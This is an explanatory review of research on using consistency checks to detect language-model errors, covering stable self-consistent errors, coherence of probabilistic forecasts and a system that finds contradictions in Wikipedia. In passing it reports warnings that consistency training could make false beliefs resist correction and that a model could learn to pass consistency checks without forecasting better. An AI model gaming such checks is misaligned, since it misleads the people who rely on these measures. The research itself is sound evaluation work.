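Cohen and colleagues read through 96 examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to the questions. One claim was that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six). When the examiner asked for the number of corners, the examinee's answer was again eight, with an added false detail about how the edges meet. The researchers suspect that in such cases the model holds many false beliefs that are "mutually consistent", so the examiner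 has no contradiction to find.

By contrast, the examiner did very well on false claims that the model had made up on request, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica. GPT-3.5 rejected 87 to 99% of these, depending on the dataset. Such claims usually conflict with the model's other beliefs, whereas a falsehood the model has learned may not.

### Errors that do not change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters for methods like semantic entropy. They tested four models on science and trivia questions, taking each model's most likely answer to each question and sampling 15 more. If the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a *self-consistent error*, another name for a systematic error.

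Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when separating right answers from errors that varied across samples. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This result is partly built into the test, because the researchers selected these errors for having samples that all agreed. Their entropy had to be close to zero, while some right answers vary a little and so are rated more likely to be wrong.

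Methods that don't count agreement among answers are a fairer test, and they also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the science questions, the average probability of the words in an answer detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 and self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC of a probe trained on labelled answers fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in some way even inside the model.

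Tan and colleagues also compared nine models ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend has continued in newer models, repeated questioning catches a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that the stable errors come from learned associations. Barack Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago", so a model may answer that he was born there. It would use the same kind of association to recall a true fact about him. If a model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston, it has no such association to draw on when it names Portland as her birthplace.

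The questions asked for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the probabilities of its possible answers changed. They counted a wrong answer as *associated* if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and as *unassociated* otherwise.

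They then sampled five answers per question and scored how well the answers agreed. With Llama 3, this consistency score separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but from associated errors with only 0.62. Results for a second model, from Mistral, were almost identical.

The first of these figures may overstate how well the method works. Most unassociated errors concerned obscure people, while correct answers mostly concerned famous ones. Counting how often people looked up each person on Wikipedia gave an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors, slightly higher than the consistency score, and 0.48 for associated ones. Much of what a consistency check detects could therefore be the subject's obscurity.

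Associated errors were also more common for popular people, whom users are more likely to ask about. For the most popular people in the test, 14% of Llama 3's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten mistakes were hard to detect. For the least popular, about one in a hundred mistakes were. Cheang and colleagues also tried training the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but the equivalent figure for associated errors was only 33%.

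### Two tests with similar scores and different errors

The share of errors that are stable depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compared 16 models on multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT, which covers medicine. They varied the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, and called a model stable on a question if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80% of the time.

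Many of the models correctly answered only 20 to 40% of the questions in both tests. On TruthfulQA, most of their errors were stable. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters kept answering that Rosa Parks was the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but far more people have written about Parks. On Med-HALT, many more errors were unstable, and the models often switched between numbers.

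Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how often their answers change with the prompt. The conversational versions of Llama 3 and the older Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters each got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right. Changing the prompt altered at least one answer on 31% of the questions for Llama 3 and on 61% for Llama 2.

The test results are not directly comparable, because the researchers varied the prompts in different ways. They shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT, but for TruthfulQA they shuffled the example questions that came before the real one, which may affect a model's answers less. Still, one would expect stable errors on TruthfulQA, because its designers built it around common misconceptions.

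Ganesh and colleagues also tested four scores that people use to detect false answers. Across the three main tests, the scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. The scores therefore carry some information about truth, but less reliably than about consistency. The researchers concluded that the scores detect consistency and not correctness. This fairly describes the results on TruthfulQA, where all four scores differed between stable and unstable answers but none differed significantly between right and wrong ones. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and older models.

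In one of their experiments, accuracy and consistency moved in opposite directions. When the models could use passages retrieved from Wikipedia, they gave more answers that were stable and correct. But many errors that had been stable became unstable, because slightly rewording the question retrieved a different passage. Someone who measured only the consistency of those answers would have thought the models had got worse.

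### Adding neutral context

If a model repeats the same guess whenever it sees the same prompt, a larger change to the prompt might dislodge it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence in front of the question that is on the same topic but has no bearing on the answer. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" precedes a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and compute

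cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers,

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. Their distance is a fairly elaborate statistic, but a simple one shows the idea. If a model names one EP in 90% of its answers without the extra sentences and in 50% with them, and otherwise names one particular other EP, the two sets differ by 0.4 and the score is 0.6. By this definition, a model that split its answers evenly in both conditions would score 1, although neither answer is stable.

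Wu and colleagues compared this with repeating the question and with paraphrasing it, averaging over 16 models.

| AUROC | Repeating | Paraphrasing | Adding context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
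| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Adding context did best every time, though mostly by a few hundredths. On SimpleQA, its scores were also much closer to the models' actual accuracy, with an average gap of 17 percentage points, compared with 39 for repetition. Paraphrasing did worst of the three, possibly because automatic rewording sometimes changes a question's meaning.

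All three methods were close to guessing on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues call many of these questions "biased", meaning that the models usually got them wrong and the added sentences made little difference. They suggest that such questions trigger misconceptions that many models share.

### Right answers that give way

A model that answers consistently in one setting may not do so in another. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they showed the model a conversation in which several other AI systems all gave the same false answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

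It would be reasonable for the model to change some of its answers, since agreement among independent witnesses is evidence, and the model had no way to detect that the researchers had made up the others' answers. But semantic entropy would have given all 995 answers the same perfect score, even though only about a third of them held up. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which answers would hold up.

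They proposed that an answer is more robust when the model also knows the facts around it. For each of 2,000 questions they collected about eight *neighbor facts*, which concern properties of the correct answer, consequences of it, or how it differs from similar things. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the original question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets the m neighbor questions right:

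score = p(original) × [p(neighbor 1) × p(neighbor 2) × ... × p(neighbor m)]^(1/m).

If a model always gets the original question right and gets three neighbor questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.36^(1/3), or about 0.71. If it always got even one neighbor question wrong, the score would be 0.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions that each model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the lowest scores to the 35% with the highest. This test was milder than the first because the simulated peers gave only one piece of misleading context.

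| Accuracy under pressure from peers | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3, version trained to reason | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 71.4% | 81.3% |

In each model, answers to questions with high scores held more often, by about ten points. Knowing the neighbor facts may not explain this difference, because those questions were also easier and about better-known subjects, and the comparison did not control for either.

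An error about a related fact can make a model's correct answer easier to overturn. In one case, a model always answered correctly that a certain railroad in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast. When asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading a misleading text that placed another stop, Burnham Junction, in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

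The score requires labels, although it sounds like a consistency check. It counts how often the model's answers match the known correct ones. The researchers also wrote the neighbor questions from the correct answer and had three experts review them. Someone who did not already know where the railroad started could not compute the score. They could instead write questions from the model's own answer, as Cohen and colleagues' examiner does, and that would have exposed the contradiction about Belfast. But Xu and colleagues tested only true answers, so their results do not show whether a model's answers to neighbor questions support its false answers less than its true ones.

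Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer to a question regardless of the surrounding text. On 100 facts that were new to the model, its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for two ordinary training methods. The training rewards consistent answers whether or not they are true, and Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make a false belief resist correction.

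### Asking a different model

Apart from document retrieval, every method so far relies on what a single model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This does not prove that the two models err independently, because the overlap would be small even for related errors if the larger model made few self-consistent errors overall.

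Tan and colleagues gave a second model the first one's answer and trained a probe on each model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. On science questions, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detected that model's self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Combining it with a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.879. But the Llama probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain may come from the larger model's greater knowledge.

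A Llama with only 3 billion parameters cannot have helped in that way, since its probe alone reached an AUROC of just 0.813. Combining its probe with the first one still raised the AUROC to 0.845, higher than either achieved alone, so the small model must have supplied some information that the first one lacked. Both probes had to be trained on labelled answers, so this remedy gives up the main advantage of checking for consistency, which is that it needs no labels.

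## Probabilities that must fit together: checking forecasts

Nobody can tell how accurate a forecast is until the outcome is known, but its consistency can be checked immediately, because the probabilities a forecaster gives for related events have to fit together. The probabilities of A and not A must add up to 1, and the probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that figure is sensible, the model should put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more.

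Probabilistic coherence is less strict than a ban on inconsistent beliefs, because it allows the author in the preface paradox to be confident of each statement in a book and still expect the book to contain an error.

### A guaranteed but small improvement

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared error, or *Brier score*. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains, the two forecasts together cost

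(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it stays dry, the two terms swap places and the total is again 0.52. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whether or not it rains, so the forecaster always does better.

Bruno de Finetti proved that such an improvement always exists for incoherent probabilities when the penalty is squared error. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the result to a wider class of measures, to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved it for every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying so and 0.2425 from saying 65%. If the penalty were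 the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, saying 65% would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is not proper.

The theorem has two parts:

- If a set of probabilities is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The guaranteed gain is usually small. If the probabilities of A and not A add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the total squared error by e²/2. That is 0.02 in the rain example, and 0.005 if the probabilities add up to 1.1. Knowing something about the weather can lower the error far more. If rain is really 80% likely, a forecaster who gives 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected total squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.50 for one who gives 0.5 for both.

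The repair also doesn't show which outcome is more likely. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are just as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5, but their penalty is 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't. Only coherent forecasts that put the chance of rain between about 49% and 51% have a lower penalty than the original whether or not it rains.

### Trusting the more coherent person

People often give incoherent probabilities. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with three judges. Chris gives one event a probability of 0, but gives 0.6 to that event happening together with another. Alice gives 0.2 to the single event and 0.1 to the combination, and Bob gives 0.1 to both. Their average forecasts are 0.10 for the single event and about 0.27 for the combination, which is impossible because two events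 can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, combined a panel's forecasts by finding the coherent set of probabilities closest to the judges' numbers, as measured by squared differences. In this example, their method would give both the single event and the combination a probability of about 0.18. This kind of adjustment made forecasts more accurate in several experiments with real data. But finding the nearest coherent set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. Predd, Kulkarni and their co-authors therefore required coherence only within small groups of related forecasts.

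Incoherence can also indicate whose forecasts to trust. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) adjusted each person's answers to be coherent, then gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%. In one study, 58 students judged four statements on each of 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether he was not, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether it was one or the other. The most useful check was whether the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin added up to the probability for "either". This check identifies people who answer 50% whenever they don't know. Their answers are coherent for a statement and its negation, but not for "either", which they put at 50% when their answers for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to 100%.

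Suppose one student gives probabilities of 0.7 for Armstrong, 0.2 for Aldrin and 0.9 for either, which are coherent because the first two add up to the third. Another student gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, which don't add up. The nearest coherent answers for the second student are about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.83. Averaging these equally with the first student's answers gives 0.58 for Armstrong. One simple scheme instead gives the most coherent person a weight of 1, the next a weight of 1/2, and so on, which raises the figure for Armstrong to 0.62.

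Weighting also helped on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. The combined forecasts were significantly more accurate when coherent adjustment also gave more weight to the people who seemed more credible.

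In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers together with data from statistical puzzles and proposed two explanations for why weighting works. In the puzzles, the right answer follows from the rules of probability, so obeying them is part of being right. On general-knowledge questions, coherence is only a sign of knowledge. For example, a student who knows that Armstrong was first will give 1, 0 and 1 without having to think about probability.

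However, coherence on one task did little to predict accuracy on another, and weighting forecasts by coherence sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when it relied almost entirely on the most coherent people. Weighting also worked less well when the question format made coherence trivial. This concern applies to language models too, since a model that can see its probability for A only has to subtract it from 1 to get the probability for not A. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore distinguishes coherence across separate chats from the weaker requirement of coherence within a single chat.

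### The first tests of language models

Fluri and colleagues studied how to check models that may one day give more accurate answers than the people judging them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. Most of the questions came from an existing dataset, Autocast. The table shows the share of cases with an inconsistency score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

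| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts move in the only possible direction, so a sprint record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes's rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

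GPT-4 seems to have improved least on Bayes's rule, but its high figure there is partly due to the scale. A score of 0.2 on the negation check requires a gap of 20 percentage points. The score for Bayes's rule is a square root, so a gap of 4 points between the two products is enough to score 0.2.

Randomness explained little of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the same question instead of rewording it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check, but rose to 17.3% on paraphrasing and 68.6% on Bayes's rule. The researchers consider these increases slight or insignificant, but doing better on the negation check did not make the model more coherent in general.

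### Measuring incoherence in money

Scores on different scales are hard to combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) solved this by measuring every inconsistency as the profit someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election, and will bet at those odds. Someone could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the Democrats win and one that pays a dollar if the Republicans win. The seller takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1. A guaranteed profit like this is called *arbitrage*, and a set of bets that produces one is called a *Dutch book*.

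Paleka and colleagues calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee in a market based on the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For probabilities p of A and q of not A, the profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, the profit is about 0.04. This profit exactly equals the rise in the total logarithmic score when both probabilities move to 0.5, so it is the improvement that the accuracy theorem guarantees. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of nearly 0.06 because the logarithmic rule is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

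A program generates the tests from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All of them are about events after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combines these into new questions, such as whether two events will both happen. A language model rates how relevant the paired questions are to each other, to filter out unrelated pairs such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice production. Another model call checks the logic of the new questions, for example that a negated question is the opposite of the original.

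The researchers built 15 forecasters from eight models and ran ten kinds of check. They compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores, leaving out forecasters that did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation between average arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from the news.

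The check that best tracked forecasting accuracy was that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both P and Q. Its correlations with accuracy on the two question sets were 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on one set but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that were more consistent on negation tended to forecast worse.

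General ability probably explains part of the pattern, since a better model is likely to be both more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for average profit.

### Why repairing forecasts may not improve them

If coherence caused accuracy, making a forecaster more coherent should improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, a program generated related questions, asked the model those as well, and replaced the original forecast with its value in the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of this repair. The total probability check requires P(A) to equal P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

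| Check used for the repair | Average profit on that check | Average profit on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 before, 0.004 after | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.013 before, 0.002 after | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 before, 0.007 after | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation almost removed that kind of inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. The accuracy theorem allows this loss of accuracy because it concerns the total penalty over all the related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to A and 0.6 to not A, and a program moves these to 0.6 and 0.4. If A happens, the total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32, but the error on A alone rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Paleka and colleagues scored only the original questions. If GPT-4o-mini was worse at answering negated questions,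 mixing in those answers would have made its forecasts worse in the same way.

The other two repairs lowered the Brier score slightly, perhaps because combining several estimates cancels some of their random errors, but the researchers did not consider the improvement reliable. Repairing forecasts with all ten checks takes 49 requests per question, and repeating the process to a depth of four would cost about $2,500 per question, even with this cheap model.

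So consistency was more useful for recognising good forecasters than for producing them. A model with more knowledge of politics tends to make more accurate and consistent political forecasts, but adjusting a weaker model's numbers doesn't give it that knowledge. A forecaster that always gives a probability of 50% would pass all three checks in the table without any knowledge of the subject. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on such checks without forecasting any better.

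### Tests of newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock prices. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form, using a separate conversation for each event. A program then searched for the bets with the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.400 and 0.383 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.817 to the two combined, a gap of about 0.033. Spreading the bets equally over the three events guarantees a profit of a third of that gap, or 0.011 per dollar staked. If all three probabilities may move by the same amount, 0.011 is also the smallest change that makes them coherent.

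Average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216, yet the two measures ranked the models very similarly (rank correlation 0.91). Coherence was therefore a good guide to which models forecast better, but not to how much better. Some models' training data may have included the actual prices, which would affect their accuracy scores.

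Extra information could make the forecasts less coherent. Adding a real news headline about the company significantly increased the profit, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

The result also depends on how researchers read a model's probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities of these two statements should add up to 1. When the researchers measured them by how likely the model was to produce "yes" or "no" as its next word, much as Hofweber and colleagues define credence, the sum was off by 0.293 on average. The model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. When it wrote out its probabilities instead, the average gap was 0.122. Jev, a model built to return probabilities, had a smaller gap of 0.064, but its probabilities for three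 labels, exactly one of which had to be right, added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

Some researchers want to train models to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty for incoherence, and the organisation LawZero plans something similar for its Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the law of total probability to test how coherent seven current models are without such training.

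Suppose a model reads a news source's record and estimates a 70% chance that the source is careful. It gives the source's latest claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the calculated probability with the model's direct answer. The questions were about invented cases with exact right answers, so he could also measure accuracy.

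The most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps that were equal on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but more of Gemini's gaps persisted however Potash phrased the question.

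Within every model, answers with larger gaps also tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The check can therefore help find a model's unreliable answers as well as compare models. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

A large gap still doesn't show which estimate to keep. Among Gemini's most incoherent answers, the calculated probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had the smaller average error.

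## Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

The probability axioms define exactly which forecasts conflict, but no such list of rules exists for an encyclopedia, because its claims can be about anything. English Wikipedia is a very large belief set, written by people who have each read only a tiny part of it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that uses language models to search it for contradictions. The work used a copy from 1 November 2024.

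CLAIRE works with *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense on their own. A fact counts as inconsistent if any other passage in Wikipedia, or any combination of passages, contradicts it. Ordinary fact-checking is easier because it usually assumes that the reference text doesn't contradict itself, so a checker can stop at the first passage that supports or refutes a claim. For example, one table in Wikipedia dated the French title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, so a fact-checker who stopped there would accept the claim that François de Bourbon became the first duke that year. Further searching would show that he was born in 1492 and received the title in 1515.

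### One contradiction, step by step

Semnani and colleagues illustrate the process with a claim about Half Dome, a granite peak in Yosemite National Park.

1. Pick a claim. From the article on the park, GPT-4o extracts the fact that Half Dome rises 4,800 feet above the valley floor.
2. Retrieve passages that might conflict. A search program finds passages close in meaning to the claim. Two of them, from articles on the history of the area and on a neighbouring valley, give the height as 4,737 feet.
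3. Gather context. The system looks for things with similar names and notes that people often confuse Half Dome with other granite domes nearby, such as Sentinel Dome. It can also ask a language model to explain unfamiliar terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.
4. Judge. A language model writes the best case for each side. One argument is that 4,737 does not match 4,800, and the other is that the difference is only rounding.
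5. Pass the case to a person. An annotator reads the passages, the notes and both arguments. In this case the annotator marked the claim as inconsistent.

Rounding is a poor explanation, since 4,737 to the nearest hundred is 4,700. But the label shows only that the heights conflict, not which one is correct. The two passages that give 4,737 use very similar wording, so they may have a common origin. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that 4,737 is correct.

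The researchers prepared cases for annotators with a version of CLAIRE that writes two arguments about each claim. When CLAIRE works alone, it instead gives each claim an inconsistency score from 0 to 1. It can take up to ten steps, using what it finds in one search to guide the next.

CLAIRE relies on what its language model has learned, such as how a birth date relates to an age, so nobody has to give it a list of rules. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of another architect, Lúcio Costa, as 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article lists his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. The article probably had the wrong name rather than the wrong age, because Niemeyer was born in 1907 and turned 29 in 1936.

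Some conflicts involve more than two passages. One article dated the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. Another placed that sentence on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated a seal from the same tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The annotators counted this as a contradiction, although an approximate date about ten years outside the 28th century is weak evidence of an error.

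### How many facts conflict

To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The researchers estimated with 99% confidence that the share across Wikipedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%, or 37.6 to 121.9 million facts. Editors have marked only a small fraction of these. Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, quotes an earlier study that collected about 1,200 articles tagged as containing a contradiction.

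The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. But the sample was small, so they can say with high confidence only that the rate is at least about 1.6%. The inconsistency rate also differs from Wikipedia's error rate, because two conflicting facts both count as inconsistent even if one is true, and a false statement doesn't count if nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts it.

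The paper also reports the share of facts that CLAIRE flagged in each subject, from 17.7% for history to 5.6% for mathematics. These flags are not confirmed contradictions. Nine of the ten subjects have rates above 9%, which is hard to reconcile with the random sample, in which CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of facts overall.

Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect tests of factual accuracy. FEVEROUS is a fact-checking test based on Wikipedia, and Semnani and colleagues estimate that other passages contradict 7.3% of the claims it labels as supported. They estimate that the same problem affects 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have a single answer. A system can lose points for answering the affected questions correctly.

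### Testing automatic detection

Semnani and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiCollide to test how well programs detect contradictions without human help. They took 10,000 short passages from a list of 50,000 important articles, and GPT-4o split these into 89,300 facts. A smaller model kept the 1,880 facts for which it found an apparent contradiction. Annotators then removed nearly half of those because mistakes in splitting the text had made them misrepresent the original passage, which left 955.

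Annotators judged 331 of the 955 facts inconsistent. More than half of these conflicts (54.7%) concerned numbers, and in 23.0% the numbers differed by a single unit, such as one year. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions, and 10.6% came from different definitions of a term. As Bayer points out, the sample was biased towards facts that were likely to conflict, so these proportions may not hold for Wikipedia as a whole. The "consistent" labels are less certain than the "inconsistent" ones, because annotators read an average of 21 passages before deciding that a fact was consistent and could have missed a contradiction elsewhere in Wikipedia.

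The table shows results on the half of the benchmark that the researchers kept for the final test, all with GPT-4o.

| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "consistent" | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| One search, each passage judged separately | 67.0% | 0.722 |
| One search, all passages judged together | 69.0% | 0.730 |
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 0.751 |

CLAIRE did only slightly better than the simpler methods, and its lead may be overstated because the annotators had seen its findings when they chose the labels. But the benchmark is harder than Wikipedia as a whole, since the filter had removed obviously consistent facts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

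Most of the benefit of gathering context came from notes distinguishing things with similar names. On the other half of the benchmark, the AUROC was 0.78 with neither kind of context, 0.80 with only these notes, 0.77 with only explanations of terms, and 0.81 with both.

### Conflicts that disappear in context

Of the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample, 21 turned out not to be contradictions. The paper describes several kinds of false alarm, some of them found while building WikiCollide.

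| Apparent conflict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The 5-cent subway fare of 1904 is worth $2 in one article and $1.70 in another, both in 2023 money | Rounding |
| The mineral chrysoberyl has the formula Al2BeO4 or BeAl2O4 | Two accepted ways to write one formula |
| Jonathan Browning, of a family of gunmakers, was born in 1859 or in 1805 | A son and a father with the same name |
| A Japanese album is called "DoriMusu 1" or "Dreams 1" | Translation |
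| Alice believes that the Earth is flat, and Bob believes that it is round | Two people's opinions |

All the systems in the test often confused people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also compared facts from different times, mostly when the atomic fact didn't mention a date. Splitting an article into single facts can cause this error, because the date may be in a neighbouring sentence.

One Wikipedia editor who tried CLAIRE complained that it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive. It therefore flagged every American building that an article listed as influenced by Palladian style. BeliefBank relied on a similar assumption, that nothing belongs to two neighbouring categories. People could read BeliefBank's rules and delete a bad one, but they couldn't do this with CLAIRE's rule because it existed only in the language model's judgement.

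Whether a difference counts as a contradiction can also depend on a convention. If one article gives a city 4.8 million inhabitants and another gives it 5 million, an annotator could reasonably label the two figures contradictory or consistent. Semnani and colleagues wrote guidelines for such cases, so their 3.3% depends partly on those guidelines.

### The trial with editors

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tested CLAIRE as a browser extension that highlights suspicious claims and links to the conflicting passages. Each spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. With CLAIRE they reported 64.7% more inconsistencies on average, and seven of the eight felt more confident finding them.

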